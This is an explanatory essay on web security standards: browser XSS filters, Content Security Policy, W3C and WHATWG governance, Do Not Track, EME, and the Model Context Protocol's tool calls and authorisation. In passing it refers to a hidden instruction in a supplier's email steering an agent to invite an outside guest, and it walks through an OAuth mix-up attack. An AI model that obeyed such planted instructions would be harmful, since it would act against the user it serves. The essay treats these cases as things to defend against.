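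Firefox never had a filter, but Chrome added one, the XSS Auditor, in 2010. It ran while the browser was parsing the page, so it could check whether the repeated text was somewhere a script could run. This made it faster and more accurate than Microsoft's filter, which searched the raw text and in the worst cases used several seconds of processor time.

Both detectors had the same basic limitation. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* explains that the Auditor could not detect whether a script that appeared in both the request and the page had come from the request. Some pages always contain the script. In others, the user has a good reason to send it, for example when editing a web page in an online editor. Some sites had to switch the filter off with the X-XSS-Protection response header.

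The browser makers also had trouble deciding what to do after a detection. At first the filters disabled only the suspicious script. Attackers learned to trigger false alarms to disable scripts that a page needed. In some cases the filter's alterations opened an XSS hole in a site that had none. Chrome 57 therefore began blocking the whole page by default. But an attacker who could tell whether the browser had blocked a page on another site could use the filter to test guesses about its contents. This weakened a more basic protection, which normally keeps one site from reading another's pages.

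### Three removals in about three years

Microsoft announced on 25 July 2018, in *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17723 and Build 18204* (2018), that it was retiring the filter from Edge, its newer browser. Eric Lawrence gave the background in text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018). A change to Edge that April had accidentally reversed one of the filter's checks, so it examined visits within a single site and ignored the visits between sites that it was built to examine. While working through the many bug reports that followed, the team concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits.

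Lawrence counted four classes of XSS, and a browser filter could address only one of them. Attackers could also test their attacks against the filter before using them. A known bypass stayed useful for a long time because Chrome shipped updates every six weeks and Internet Explorer took at least a few months. Making the filter stricter would have produced more false alarms.

Google's Thomas Sepez gave similar reasons for removing Chrome's XSS Auditor on 15 July 2019 in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove: XSSAuditor*. There were many ways round the Auditor, it broke some legitimate sites, its information leaks had proved difficult to fix, and "once detected, there's nothing good to do". Mike West, who also worked on Chrome's security, approved the removal but wished they could have made the Auditor work. Google disabled it on 5 August, then deleted the code for Chrome 78. Apple kept its copy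 until at least September 2021, when Brent Fulgham wrote in *Intent to Remove: XSS Auditor* that its benefit was small and "perhaps nonexistent".

Google gave three weeks' notice, compared with about 17 months for TLS 1.0. It could move quickly because no working site depended on the Auditor, and removing it would let a few blocked pages load again. None of these announcements includes a count of the attacks the filters had stopped, so the case for removal rests on the engineers' judgement. That judgement is more convincing because three companies reached it separately, although Apple was partly following the others.

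### A policy, line by line

Content Security Policy (CSP) takes a different approach. A site declares in advance what its pages may load and run, and the browser blocks everything else. The idea began as a Mozilla proposal, after what Mozilla's *Security/CSP* describes as dozens of high-profile attacks in 2008. The calendar company could send this policy with each page:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
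  default-src 'self';
  img-src *;
  script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com;
  object-src 'none';
  report-uri /csp-reports
```

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `default-src 'self'` | Anything not covered by another line must come from the calendar's own site. |
| `img-src *` | Images can come from anywhere. |
| `script-src 'self' https://cdn.example.com` | Script files can come from the calendar's own site or one other host. Scripts written directly into the page do not run. |
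| `object-src 'none'` | Plug-ins such as Flash do not run. |
| `report-uri /csp-reports` | The browser sends a report to this address when it blocks something. |

If a guest puts a script in a note and the server fails to replace the `<`, the browser still blocks the script because it is written directly into the page. The browser does not have to determine whether the script is malicious, and would block a harmless one too.

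The report is a short structured message. The example in W3C (2014) lists the page, the blocked address, the rule the page broke and the full policy. The specification had browsers shorten the blocked address to its hostname, since a full address might contain a user's login details. To find out what a policy would break, a site can also send it in report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations but blocks nothing.

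The W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) presents CSP as a second line of defence against programmers' mistakes and states that it does not replace careful handling of outside text.

### Three versions in fourteen years

Firefox and Chromium had experimental versions of CSP by 2011. The first W3C version became a Candidate Recommendation on 15 November 2012, and W3C (2012) expected it to advance as early as the end of that month. It never became a Recommendation. In 2014 W3C's Web Application Security Working Group decided to retire it as a Note, which is not a standard, and concentrate on CSP Level 2.

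W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 2 publication history* runs from a first draft in December 2012 to a Recommendation on 15 December 2016. The working group spent part of that time waiting for evidence, because only one complete implementation existed when it asked to make Level 2 a Candidate Recommendation. The first draft of Level 3 came out in January 2016, eleven months before Level 2 was finished. Chromium had implemented most of that draft by 2016, but Level 3 was still a Working Draft in August 2026, so site owners who wanted the newest protections had relied on an unfinished text for a decade.

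### The 2016 study

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two colleagues at Google measured how well these policies worked. They used a Google search index of about 106 billion web addresses on a billion hostnames, and found CSP on roughly 1.7 million of the hostnames, or 0.16%. A million of these belonged to five e-commerce applications and shared a few policies, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once.

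| Policies | Number | Share giving no protection against XSS |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies that tried to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Strict policies without the most obvious faults | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Counted by hostname, 99.34% of the sites with CSP got no protection from it against XSS.

The most common fault was the keyword `'unsafe-inline'`, which allows scripts written directly into the page, and also the attacks that CSP was meant to stop. It appeared without any further safeguard in 88% of the policies in the second row. Many sites had been built with such scripts throughout, and adding the keyword was much less work than rewriting the pages.

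The stricter policies mostly failed because of the hosts they allowed. Permission to load scripts from a host covers everything on that host, and many popular hosts offer a service that inserts text from the request into a script, or a library that turns ordinary page text into commands. These features are harmless on their own, so the host's owner has no reason to remove them. The owner may also never have heard of the sites that trust the host. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Level 2 let sites limit permission to a particular folder on a host, but a privacy problem forced the W3C to relax this check after redirects, which made it unreliable.

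The researchers looked for only a few kinds of unsafe host, so the true failure rate may have been higher. But a faulty policy does not make a site vulnerable if its programmers have handled outside text correctly, and about a tenth of the policies were still in report-only mode. The study also supported a feature that Google's own browser had already shipped, which is a reason to examine the proposed remedy closely but hardly affects the count of faulty policies.

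When Microsoft retired its filter, it told customers that standards such as CSP still protected them. But according to the study, very few sites had a policy two years earlier, and almost none of those policies worked. Microsoft may still have been right to retire the filter, but most sites had nothing ready to replace it.

### Nonces, strict-dynamic and Trusted Types

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites stop listing hosts and mark individual scripts. For each page it sends, the server makes up a random value, called a nonce, and puts it in both the policy and the tag of every script it means to run:

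```
Content-Security-Policy:
  script-src 'nonce-r4nd0m' 'strict-dynamic';
  object-src 'none'

<script nonce="r4nd0m" src="/calendar.js"></script>
```

The guest who wrote the malicious note could not have known the value, so the browser ignores the guest's script. Hosts no longer matter.

Nonces alone break pages whose scripts load other scripts, because the loaded scripts have no nonce. The keyword `'strict-dynamic'` fixes this by extending trust from a script with a nonce to the scripts it loads. Google Maps Activities, which had four million monthly users, first used a policy that listed allowed addresses. In 2015, Google's engineers made five major changes to that policy to keep up with the application, and it grew to 15 long addresses, at least one of them unsafe. They then switched to nonces with `'strict-dynamic'` and had not needed to change the policy again by the time of the study.

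A nonce does not help if outside text ends up inside a script that the site has marked, or if a marked script uses that text to choose what to load next. Trusted Types deals with a related gap, in which the site's own script inserts outside text into the page. When this feature is on, the browser functions that turn text into page content or code accept only values of a special type instead of plain text. The site's programmers create these values in a few places where they can check the text first, so a reviewer can look at those places instead of the whole program.

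### Adoption since then

In July 2025, HTTP Archive found a Content Security Policy (CSP) on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% the year before, as reported in the *Security* chapter of its 2025 Web Almanac. CentralCSP, a company in the CSP business, later found CSP on 22.0% of a different set of domains for its *State of the web*.

Much of this growth has little to do with XSS. One of the two most common directives switches connections to HTTPS, and the other controls which sites can display the page in a frame. Each appears in about half of all CSP headers. Among sites that restrict scripts, 92% include `'unsafe-inline'`, about 20% use nonces and about 10% use `'strict-dynamic'`.

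The 92% figure overstates the problem, because current browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when the policy also has a nonce, and sites may keep the keyword for older browsers. Even if every site with a nonce also had the keyword, about 72% would have it without a nonce. A few of those may be safe because they list fingerprints of permitted scripts instead. But nonces are much more common than in 2016, when fewer than 1% of distinct policies that restricted scripts used them.

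The figures for Trusted Types are harder to interpret. One identical policy that enables it made up 12% of CSP headers on mobile pages but under 3% on desktop, and HTTP Archive could not explain why. The policy includes a reporting address that refers to Android, so its use probably reflects one company's decision more than a general trend.

Site-building companies can make such decisions for thousands of customers at once. About 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder and almost all LiveJournal pages had CSP. As with RPKI, a few large operators can spread a protection faster than many separate owners, although a single policy for every customer has to be loose enough not to break their pages.

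### Why the W3C left detection to the browsers

The W3C nearly included the browsers' filters in the standard. Early drafts of Level 2 had a directive called `reflected-xss` that let a site tell the filter to do nothing, remove the suspicious script or block the page. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz thought it should be uncontroversial, since it only standardized the existing X-XSS-Protection header.

Brian Smith objected in February 2015 that it seemed very difficult to specify accurately what the existing filters did. The draft also did not explain what should happen when two policies conflicted, and servers would have to keep sending the old header for years anyway. The group had marked the reflected-xss directive as at risk while waiting to hear whether Microsoft would implement it in Internet Explorer. It dropped the directive that year, although Chrome had already shipped it. When West proposed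 removing it in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove: The reflected-xss CSP directive* (2016), he knew of only one page that relied on it alone to turn off the filter.

The W3C therefore standardised a language for policies and a format for violation reports, and left each browser maker to decide how to detect attacks, or whether to try. This division was sensible because a conformance test can check that a browser blocks a script from an unlisted host, where the policy determines the right answer. A test of a filter would go out of date as soon as attackers found a new way round the filter, and the standards process was too slow to keep up, since Level 2 took four years to become a standard. Microsoft and Google could also drop their filters without asking the W3C, because the standard didn't cover detection.

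An agent specification could make a similar division, but only part of CSP would carry over. A nonce beside the manager's request would not help, because nothing forces a model to ignore unmarked text. But a tool call has a formal structure, so ordinary software can compare it with a declared policy without understanding the email that prompted it. The calendar company could refuse any invitation to an address outside the office if the agent had just read a message from a stranger. This rule would stop the hidden instruction in the supplier's email, but it would also stop the agent from inviting the supplier to Thursday's meeting. A manager who made an exception for outside guests would weaken the protection, much as a site does when it adds `'unsafe-inline'`.

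## Browser makers' power at the W3C over HTML, tracking and copy protection

Browser makers have had a great deal of power over what the W3C standardises and what it leaves to them. In 2004 three of them went outside the W3C to write HTML, and the W3C eventually adopted their text. The main browsers all eventually sent a signal called Do Not Track, but most advertisers ignored it and the W3C abandoned the standard. In 2017 the W3C approved a copy-protection standard that Google, Microsoft and Netflix had proposed, although 57 member organisations voted against it.

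### Three browser makers leave

In the early 2000s, the W3C planned to replace HTML with XHTML, a stricter language built on the data format XML. Browsers had always guessed what the author meant when a tag was missing or misplaced. XML software has to stop at the first such mistake, so one unclosed tag in a guest's note could make the browser show an error message instead of the calendar company's whole page. XHTML 2, which was then in development, was also incompatible with existing pages.

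At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Opera and Mozilla argued for extending HTML in small steps that older browsers could handle. W3C (2004) recorded two straw polls in which participants rejected the idea, by 11 to 8 in one form and by 14 to 8 in another. Ian Hickson, then at Opera, wrote that every browser maker present favoured some version of the proposal, but that other members easily outnumbered them. He also wrote, in an account preserved in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, that the only sustained applause on the first day was for a suggestion to drop HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the plan.

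Days later, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and began writing the next HTML themselves. The W3C had majority support at the meeting, but no major browser maker was willing to build XHTML 2. Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer was used by more than nine in ten people, stayed out of WHATWG, but it wasn't building XHTML either. Its browser could not display XHTML pages sent in the proper XML form until 2011.

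In October 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's Director, wrote that the attempt to move the world to XML all at once "didn't work" (quoted in van Kesteren, *Victory*, 2006). The W3C returned to HTML and closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009. The W3C and the WHATWG parted again in 2012, according to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), leaving two versions of HTML. The W3C issued numbered editions, while the WHATWG continuously updated a single text. Browser programmers mostly worked from the WHATWG version.

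The W3C also planned its own new edition of the Document Object Model (DOM), the interface through which scripts change a page. All four main browser makers opposed it in April 2018, according to the blog post *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019). The W3C and the WHATWG reached an agreement on 28 May 2019. Under the terms published in W3C (2019), the WHATWG writes HTML and the DOM, and the W3C comments on them and can endorse a snapshot as a Recommendation. The W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1.

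W3C members who object to something in the text go first to the WHATWG's editors and then to its Steering Group. The W3C can decline to endorse that snapshot. As a last resort, it can publish its own version, but the WHATWG may then end the agreement. Most of the terms are not legally binding, and either side can leave on nine months' notice. The W3C later extended the arrangement to further specifications (W3C, 2021).

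### How a living standard changes

The WHATWG calls its texts living standards because they never reach a final edition. Anyone who promises to license any relevant patents free of charge can propose a change, such as a new HTML attribute, without paying or joining. Under the Working Mode, the WHATWG's rules for changes, an addition needs support from at least two implementers, preferably stated as "we would like to implement this soon".

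The change should also come with tests for a public suite that the browser makers share, and someone must file a bug report for each browser that fails them. The editor then adds the attribute, which becomes part of the standard immediately, without a last call. A feature can be removed only if few browsers support it or browsers are already dropping it, so old pages seldom break even though the text changes constantly. These changes make the text hard for other standards bodies to cite. The WHATWG keeps permanent snapshots but discourages those bodies from relying on them, because they contain mistakes that it has since fixed.

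WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* gives the editor sole authority to change the text. In a dispute, the editor chooses the option they expect more than one implementer to support. A participant who disagrees can appeal to the Steering Group, which decides "in its sole discretion". The Steering Group can also overrule or remove the editor, a power comparable to the veto held by MCP's lead maintainers.

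Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla signed the WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) and still supplied the Steering Group's representatives in early 2026. A new member must develop and widely distribute a major browser engine, the software that turns a page's code into what the user sees. The existing members must also agree unanimously to admit it. Ordinary decisions that go to a vote need a two-thirds majority, which means three of the four members. Opera, one of the WHATWG's founders, gave up its own engine in 2013 and has no seat, though Microsoft kept its seat after moving its Edge browser to Google's engine in 2020.

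WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* justifies this membership on the grounds that the group's main job is to settle disagreements over whether the leading browsers will implement something. Engine makers do know better than anyone else what their browsers will implement.

The broader case for giving implementers so much power is that a standard helps no one if nobody ships it. The W3C spent years on XHTML 2, and users got nothing from it. In *Working mode*, Van Kesteren described producing standards that browsers do not follow consistently as "writing fiction". Hickson complained in 2004 that nobody had ever written a web specification in enough detail. Programmers usually discover which details are missing when they try to implement one.

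Released products expose errors that reviewers miss. If three browsers treat a malformed date one way and the specification requires another, correcting the specification may be easier and safer than changing the browsers, because pages already depend on the browsers' behaviour. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) describes engineers writing tests of current behaviour before they discuss a change. In one case, developers of WebKit, Apple's browser engine, had a patch and were contributing tests before the editor accepted the new text. The TLS 1.3 trials exposed faulty firewalls in the same way.

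This is a strong argument for letting implementers block features they will not build, but it does not show that only implementers should be able to block features.

### Do Not Track

A news page often loads adverts and invisible images from other companies. If one of those companies also has material on a shopping site and a health site, it can use a cookie to recognise the same browser on all three and build a profile of the reader. Do Not Track let people ask companies not to do this. With the setting on, the browser added one line to every request:

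`DNT: 1`

A value of 0 meant the user agreed to tracking, and no line meant the user had expressed no preference. The browser did not enforce the request. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple added the setting in early 2011, and Google followed in November 2012. The W3C formed a working group in September 2011 to decide, among other things, what a company that received the signal had to do.

Privacy groups wanted the company to stop collecting records of a person's activity across different sites. Advertising companies were more willing to stop using those records to choose adverts than to stop collecting them, and they wanted exceptions for purposes such as billing and market research. The group eventually dealt with the question in a separate document from the one defining the signal. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) set out practices that a server could claim to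 follow. Without an agreed meaning for the signal, a user who switched the setting on couldn't know what they had asked for.

The quarrel over default settings was worse. In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user turned it off. Microsoft argued that people should have privacy without having to look for a setting, but the group's draft required the signal to reflect the user's choice. An advertising company might have accepted losing profiles of the minority who looked for the setting, but it was not going to give up profiles of everyone who used a popular browser.

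Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft Do Not Track standard, wrote a change to the Apache web server that discarded the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. Yahoo and the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, said they would not honour it either. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015. The default had given advertisers a respectable reason to ignore the signal, but their reluctance to stop collecting data suggests that many would have looked for another reason without it.

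The alliance left the working group in September 2013. Peter Swire, who had recently stepped down as co-chair, was among those who doubted the effort would succeed, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. The remaining participants turned to a related use, letting sites record the consent that European privacy law requires (W3C, *Tracking Protection Working Group*). Jia (2019) announced the group's closure on 17 January 2019.

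The specification had reached Candidate Recommendation, but the W3C republished it as a Note. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* says the reason was too little deployment and no sign that more was coming. Participants disagreed about whom that explanation should blame. A draft said that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard, but Seltzer, who worked for the W3C, thought the problem was too few sites. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* blamed browser makers for hardly trying to build the consent feature and advertisers for refusing to respect the signal. Baycloud sold consent tools and had hoped for a standard, but its account is consistent with the W3C's.

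After nearly eight years, the standard had not fixed the weakness it was meant to address. Browser makers could ask every website not to track users, but they could not make any of them comply. They could, however, block tracking themselves. Apple began limiting tracking cookies in Safari in 2017 and removed Do Not Track in 2019, partly because the signal could itself help companies recognise a browser. Governments could also give a signal legal force. Californian law requires businesses to treat a later signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request to stop selling a person's data, and Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle allegations that included ignoring it.

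### What Encrypted Media Extensions opened and left closed

Film companies usually require streaming services to use digital rights management (DRM), software that lets a customer watch a film but not copy it. DRM on the web used to run in plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight, which had wide access to the user's computer and a long record of security holes. Browser makers wanted to drop plug-ins without losing Netflix. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which the W3C took up in 2013, offered a way to do so.

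EME is a set of commands for a page's scripts. When someone presses play:

1. The browser finds that the video is encrypted and tells the page's script.
2. The script asks the browser for a content decryption module (CDM), the software that will handle the keys.
3. The module writes a licence request, and the script forwards it to the streaming service.
4. The service returns a licence containing the key. The script passes it to the module, which decrypts the film.

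The EME standard covers the commands but leaves the decryption module closed. Google, Microsoft and Apple each have their own module. EME requires browsers to support only a simple system called Clear Key, which does not hide the key from the user and so does not satisfy film companies. A small browser maker could therefore implement the whole standard and still be unable to play a Netflix film without a licence from a module's owner. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's appeal to the W3C (EFF, 2017), module owners license only companies that promise not to do certain lawful things.

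In the W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), Berners-Lee argued for Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let browsers play copy-protected video. He said that if the W3C refused to standardize EME, browser makers would build it elsewhere or film companies would send viewers to apps. An app can record exactly what a person watches and may also get access to their calendar, whereas a browser can run the decryption module in a sandbox, with little access to the rest of the computer.

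He conceded that the specification did not define how well the sandbox had to protect the user. When someone commenting on his post asked whether Mozilla would like the specification to define this, another commenter answered "Of course" and linked to an old request. Paul Cotton of Microsoft, the group's chair, replied that the request was outside its charter.

### The proposed promise not to sue

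Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing DRM, in many cases even for a lawful purpose. A researcher who suspects that a decryption module leaks viewing histories may have to bypass its protection to find out, and a cautious lawyer would tell them not to publish. Other countries have similar laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) offered to drop its opposition to EME if the companies involved gave up part of the power these laws give them.

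The text EFF published would have barred everyone in the working group from using anti-circumvention laws to sue a person for bypassing an implementation of EME, publishing a version that did not comply with the standard, or disclosing a flaw. Participants could still have sued for copyright infringement. EFF modelled the idea on the W3C's patent policy, which already required members to license patents free of charge so that anyone could implement a standard safely.

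The first part of this promise covered much more than security research. It would have protected a programmer who wrote a tool for copying films, and the film company would have had to prove infringement. EFF wanted this breadth because it would also protect competing players and, for example, software that scanned films for flashing lights to warn viewers with epilepsy. But it gave companies a reason, unrelated to hiding flaws, to refuse the promise.

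A W3C task force discussed the promise for several months. The W3C reported in 2016 that a large majority of members had declined both EFF's text and another member's variant. EFF said in its appeal that nobody had ever put the question to the membership. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the discussions were confidential and the W3C's account gives no figures.

The dispute grew, and when the group's charter came up for extension, Le Hégaret (2017), who managed the W3C's project work, counted about 23 objections. In June 2017 Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, started from a much narrower promise in the thread *A potential compromise on EME?*, suggesting that it protect only researchers looking for privacy and security flaws. Cory Doctorow of EFF replied that EFF could not support it because it left out accessibility and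 competing products. Mark Watson of Netflix answered that a similar proposal from the Russian company Yandex had attracted little interest more than a year earlier, and that he had nothing new to say.

A vote on Hall's version would have shown whether the companies objected to protecting researchers or only to the breadth of EFF's text, but EFF's refusal made it easier for them to avoid saying which.

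### The Director's decision and the members' vote

W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) gives the Director's answers to seven objections.

| Objection | Director's answer |
|---|---|
| Too little protection for users | Asked the editor to gather the limits on decryption modules in one place, including a ban on separate network connections |
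| Free software cannot fully support it | Browsers can use Clear Key, and no browser has to implement EME |
| The standard does not define the modules | Overruled for the first version, open for later ones |
| No promise about anti-circumvention law | Overruled |
| Harder to adapt video for disabled people | Tests found no barrier to captions, transcripts or audio description |
| Harder for new browsers to compete | Some new browsers already supported EME and a popular module |
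| Archives will lose films | Agreed that this was a problem, but ruled it out of scope |

He rejected the promise because members had strongly supported starting the work without one, and he did not think a minority should now block a group that had done what its charter asked. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, because Cotton had already cited the charter in declining to let the group discuss the promise or the sandbox. Whoever set the charter's scope in 2013 had decided much of the dispute before most of the objectors knew it would arise.

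EFF appealed, and more than 5% of members supported the request, which was enough to force a vote (Mercier, 2017). EFF had wanted members to decide whether the companies should negotiate a promise before publication, but members voted only on whether they approved the decision to publish. While the vote was under way, Pitts (2017) published the objection of one member, the Ethereum Foundation, in *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*.

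According to W3C (2017), 108 members voted in favour of publishing EME and 57 against, with 20 abstentions, so 65% of those who took a side supported it. Fewer than half of the W3C's more than 400 members voted. The W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017. EFF resigned the same day, in a letter that accused supporters of imposing their will on "a sizeable group of objectors".

In *Reflections on the EME debate*, the W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, defended the process, arguing that the critics had improved the specification's security, privacy and accessibility even though they did not get the promise they wanted. Since 2018 a broader US exemption has let researchers bypass DRM for good-faith security work, but it applies only in the US and officials reconsider it every three years. The Director's confidence about new browsers looks weaker since 2019, when Samuel Maddock,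 who was building a small open-source browser, reported that Google had refused him its DRM module after a four-month wait.

### Who could say no

The critics' best argument, which applies to all three cases, is that some participants could in effect veto a decision regardless of the W3C's rules. Browser makers could refuse to build a feature, advertisers could ignore a signal, and film companies could keep their films off the web. Users, small browser makers and researchers could file objections, but they had nothing to withhold that would give them similar power. A user could switch browsers, but the main ones all supported EME. A researcher could decline to study a decryption module, but its maker probably preferred that it not be studied. Berners-Lee was right that the companies would go ahead anyway, but only powerful participants can use that argument.

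Requiring decisions to favour users when interests conflict is a better remedy than giving every member a veto, because a body with hundreds of vetoes would approve very little. Mark Nottingham set out this principle for the Internet Architecture Board in *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), published as RFC 8890. By end users he means the people whose activities a standard supports, not the companies that implement it. He advises standards writers to consult people outside their own circle and look for harm to users. When the needs of different users conflict, he says, standards writers should not accept harm to one group to benefit another. The document is advice to the IETF and came out after all three disputes had ended, but it is still useful for judging them.

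HTML passes the test fairly easily, because users needed their existing pages to keep working and the WHATWG protected that. On Do Not Track, the test supports the privacy groups' reading of the signal and, to some extent, Microsoft's default, but it offers no way to make an advertiser comply. On EME, both sides claimed to speak for users. A person watching a film was probably safer with EME than with a plug-in, which favours publishing the standard. The promise would not have harmed that person unless the companies had walked out over it. The W3C fails the test on this point, because leaving the promise out protected the companies' legal rights.

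Capture requires control of the rules as well as putting companies' interests first, so favouring them on one point does not prove it. Winning an argument, supplying better evidence or declining to build something is influence rather than capture.

The WHATWG's four companies have control. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that they had used it against others, for example by refusing a seat to a qualified engine maker or by repeatedly rejecting well-founded accessibility objections when a fix would have cost them money. The Steering Group keeps its decisions in a public repository, so an outsider could check for this.

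With Do Not Track, capture would have meant a finished standard whose definition of tracking let advertisers claim compliance without changing anything, but the group never finished a standard. Google's role is harder to judge because it sold advertising as well as making a browser. If internal documents showed that Google had held back the consent feature to protect advertising revenue, they would be evidence of a conflict of interest, but one company's refusal to build a feature would not mean it controlled the specification.

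EME comes closest to capture. A majority of voting members approved it and browsers had already shipped it, so its publication looks like influence rather than capture. The absence of the promise EFF wanted is more suspicious, because the W3C needed the cooperation of the companies that would have had to give something up. The strongest evidence would be the confidential figures from 2016, broken down by whether each member sold or used DRM. The case for capture would be good if most members with no stake in DRM had wanted the promise, but if they had also voted against it, EFF simply lost the vote.

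## The Model Context Protocol and its rules for change

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is far younger than HTML, and fewer people decide what goes into it. It had five versions in under 21 months, and the latest, dated 28 July 2026, broke compatibility with the previous one. Either of two people can veto any change, and both work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic published MCP as open source in November 2024. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers had built it over the previous few months, according to the project's second-anniversary post, reprinted in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). By November 2026, its official libraries (software development kits, or SDKs) had passed five billion downloads, more than 4.5 billion of them in the preceding year. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures are a better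 measure of growth than of the number of users.

### What happens in a tool call

An MCP client is the part of an agent that sends requests, and an MCP server is the outside program that answers them. For example, the calendar company might run a server with a tool called `create_event`.

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary prose and a schema, which is a formal list of the fields the tool accepts.
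2. The client passes this list to the model along with the manager's request. The model picks `create_event` and fills in the fields.
3. The client sends the tool call, and the server carries it out and returns a result.

Under the July 2026 version, the call for Thursday's meeting could look like this. The layout follows an example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
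Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_event

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "create_event",
   "arguments": {
     "title": "Supplier meeting",
     "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00+11:00",
     "guests": ["sales@supplier.example"]},
   "_meta": {
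     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "office-agent", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The part in braces uses JSON-RPC, a general format for asking another program to do something. The model supplied the contents of `arguments`, and the client added `_meta`, which gives the protocol version and identifies the client. The server replies with the same `id` and a result marked `complete`.

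The request's headers repeat the method and the tool's name from the body, so a company's gateway can apply its rules without reading the body. The server rejects the call if the two copies differ, because otherwise an attacker could show the gateway a harmless tool's name while calling a dangerous one. TLS 1.3's designers took the opposite approach and hid more of the handshake from network equipment between the client and the server. MCP's design encourages gateways to rely on these headers, which may make them hard to change later.

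Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user before it can complete a call. If the calendar company wants approval before inviting an outside guest, its server returns a result marked `input_required` with a question. The client asks the manager, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. This would give the manager a chance to notice the address that came from the hidden line in the supplier's email.

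### Five versions

MCP names each version by its date.

| Version | Days since the previous one | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | First version, using a connection method called HTTP+SSE |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | Authorisation, request batching and a replacement for HTTP+SSE |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Batching removed, authorisation tightened |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | Experimental support for long-running tasks, formal governance, ranking of SDKs |
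| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Handshake and sessions removed, deprecation policy adopted |

Batching let a client put several requests into one message. The maintainers removed it after 84 days without deprecating it first. Anyone who had implemented it that spring had wasted the work, but few products can have come to depend on it in that time. Under MCP's current policy, the maintainers could not have removed it before the July 2026 version, and servers would have had to handle it until then.

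The experimental support for long-running tasks also changed quickly. After eight months the maintainers redesigned it and moved it out of the core specification into an optional extension, so anyone who had built on the first design had to migrate.

### Authorisation

The March 2025 version added a way, based on the existing OAuth standard, for an agent to prove that it acts for the office manager. The manager signs in at the calendar company's authorisation server and approves the agent's access. The server sends the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token to attach to its tool calls. The June 2025 version required the client to specify which server each token was for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to use the token elsewhere.

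One client may deal with many authorisation servers, and this exposes it to what security researchers call a mix-up attack. Suppose the manager connects the agent to a malicious tool:

1. The client starts a login with the attacker's authorisation server and makes a note of which server it is using.
2. The attacker's server sends the manager's browser on to the calendar company's real login page, and the manager approves.
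3. The calendar company sends a code to the client. The client thinks the code came from the attacker's server, so it sends the code there to exchange it for a token.

The attacker now has a code for the manager's calendar. RFC 9207, which the IETF published in 2022, prevents this by adding the issuing server's name to the response. The client compares that name with the one it recorded earlier and stops if they differ.

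MCP adopted this check in July 2026, 16 months after it adopted OAuth. The check closes the hole only when the authorisation server sends its name, although the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement describes the change as closing the hole. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, authorisation servers "SHOULD" send the name, and clients must check it if it is there. The maintainers expect a later version to require clients to refuse responses without it.

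The July version also began to retire Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers itself with each new authorisation server and receives an identifier. Under the replacement, the agent's maker publishes a description of the client at a web address, and the client uses that address as its identifier everywhere.

### The end of sessions

Before July 2026, a client began with a handshake, in which it and the server agreed on a protocol version and listed their features. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. A calendar company with twenty copies of its server had to route each client back to the copy that held its session, or keep the sessions in a store that all twenty could read.

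Now that each request carries its own version and feature list, any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to keep information between calls gives the model an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it in the next call. If the server does not support the client's version, it returns an error. A client can check beforehand which versions the server supports.

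The maintainers removed sessions and the handshake in the same release in which they promised twelve months' notice of future removals. When they announced the release candidate, they conceded that the release broke existing software and wrote, "We don't intend for that to be the norm" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They froze the text on 21 May 2026 and gave developers about ten weeks to test it. They had allowed 14 days for the November 2025 version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release*.

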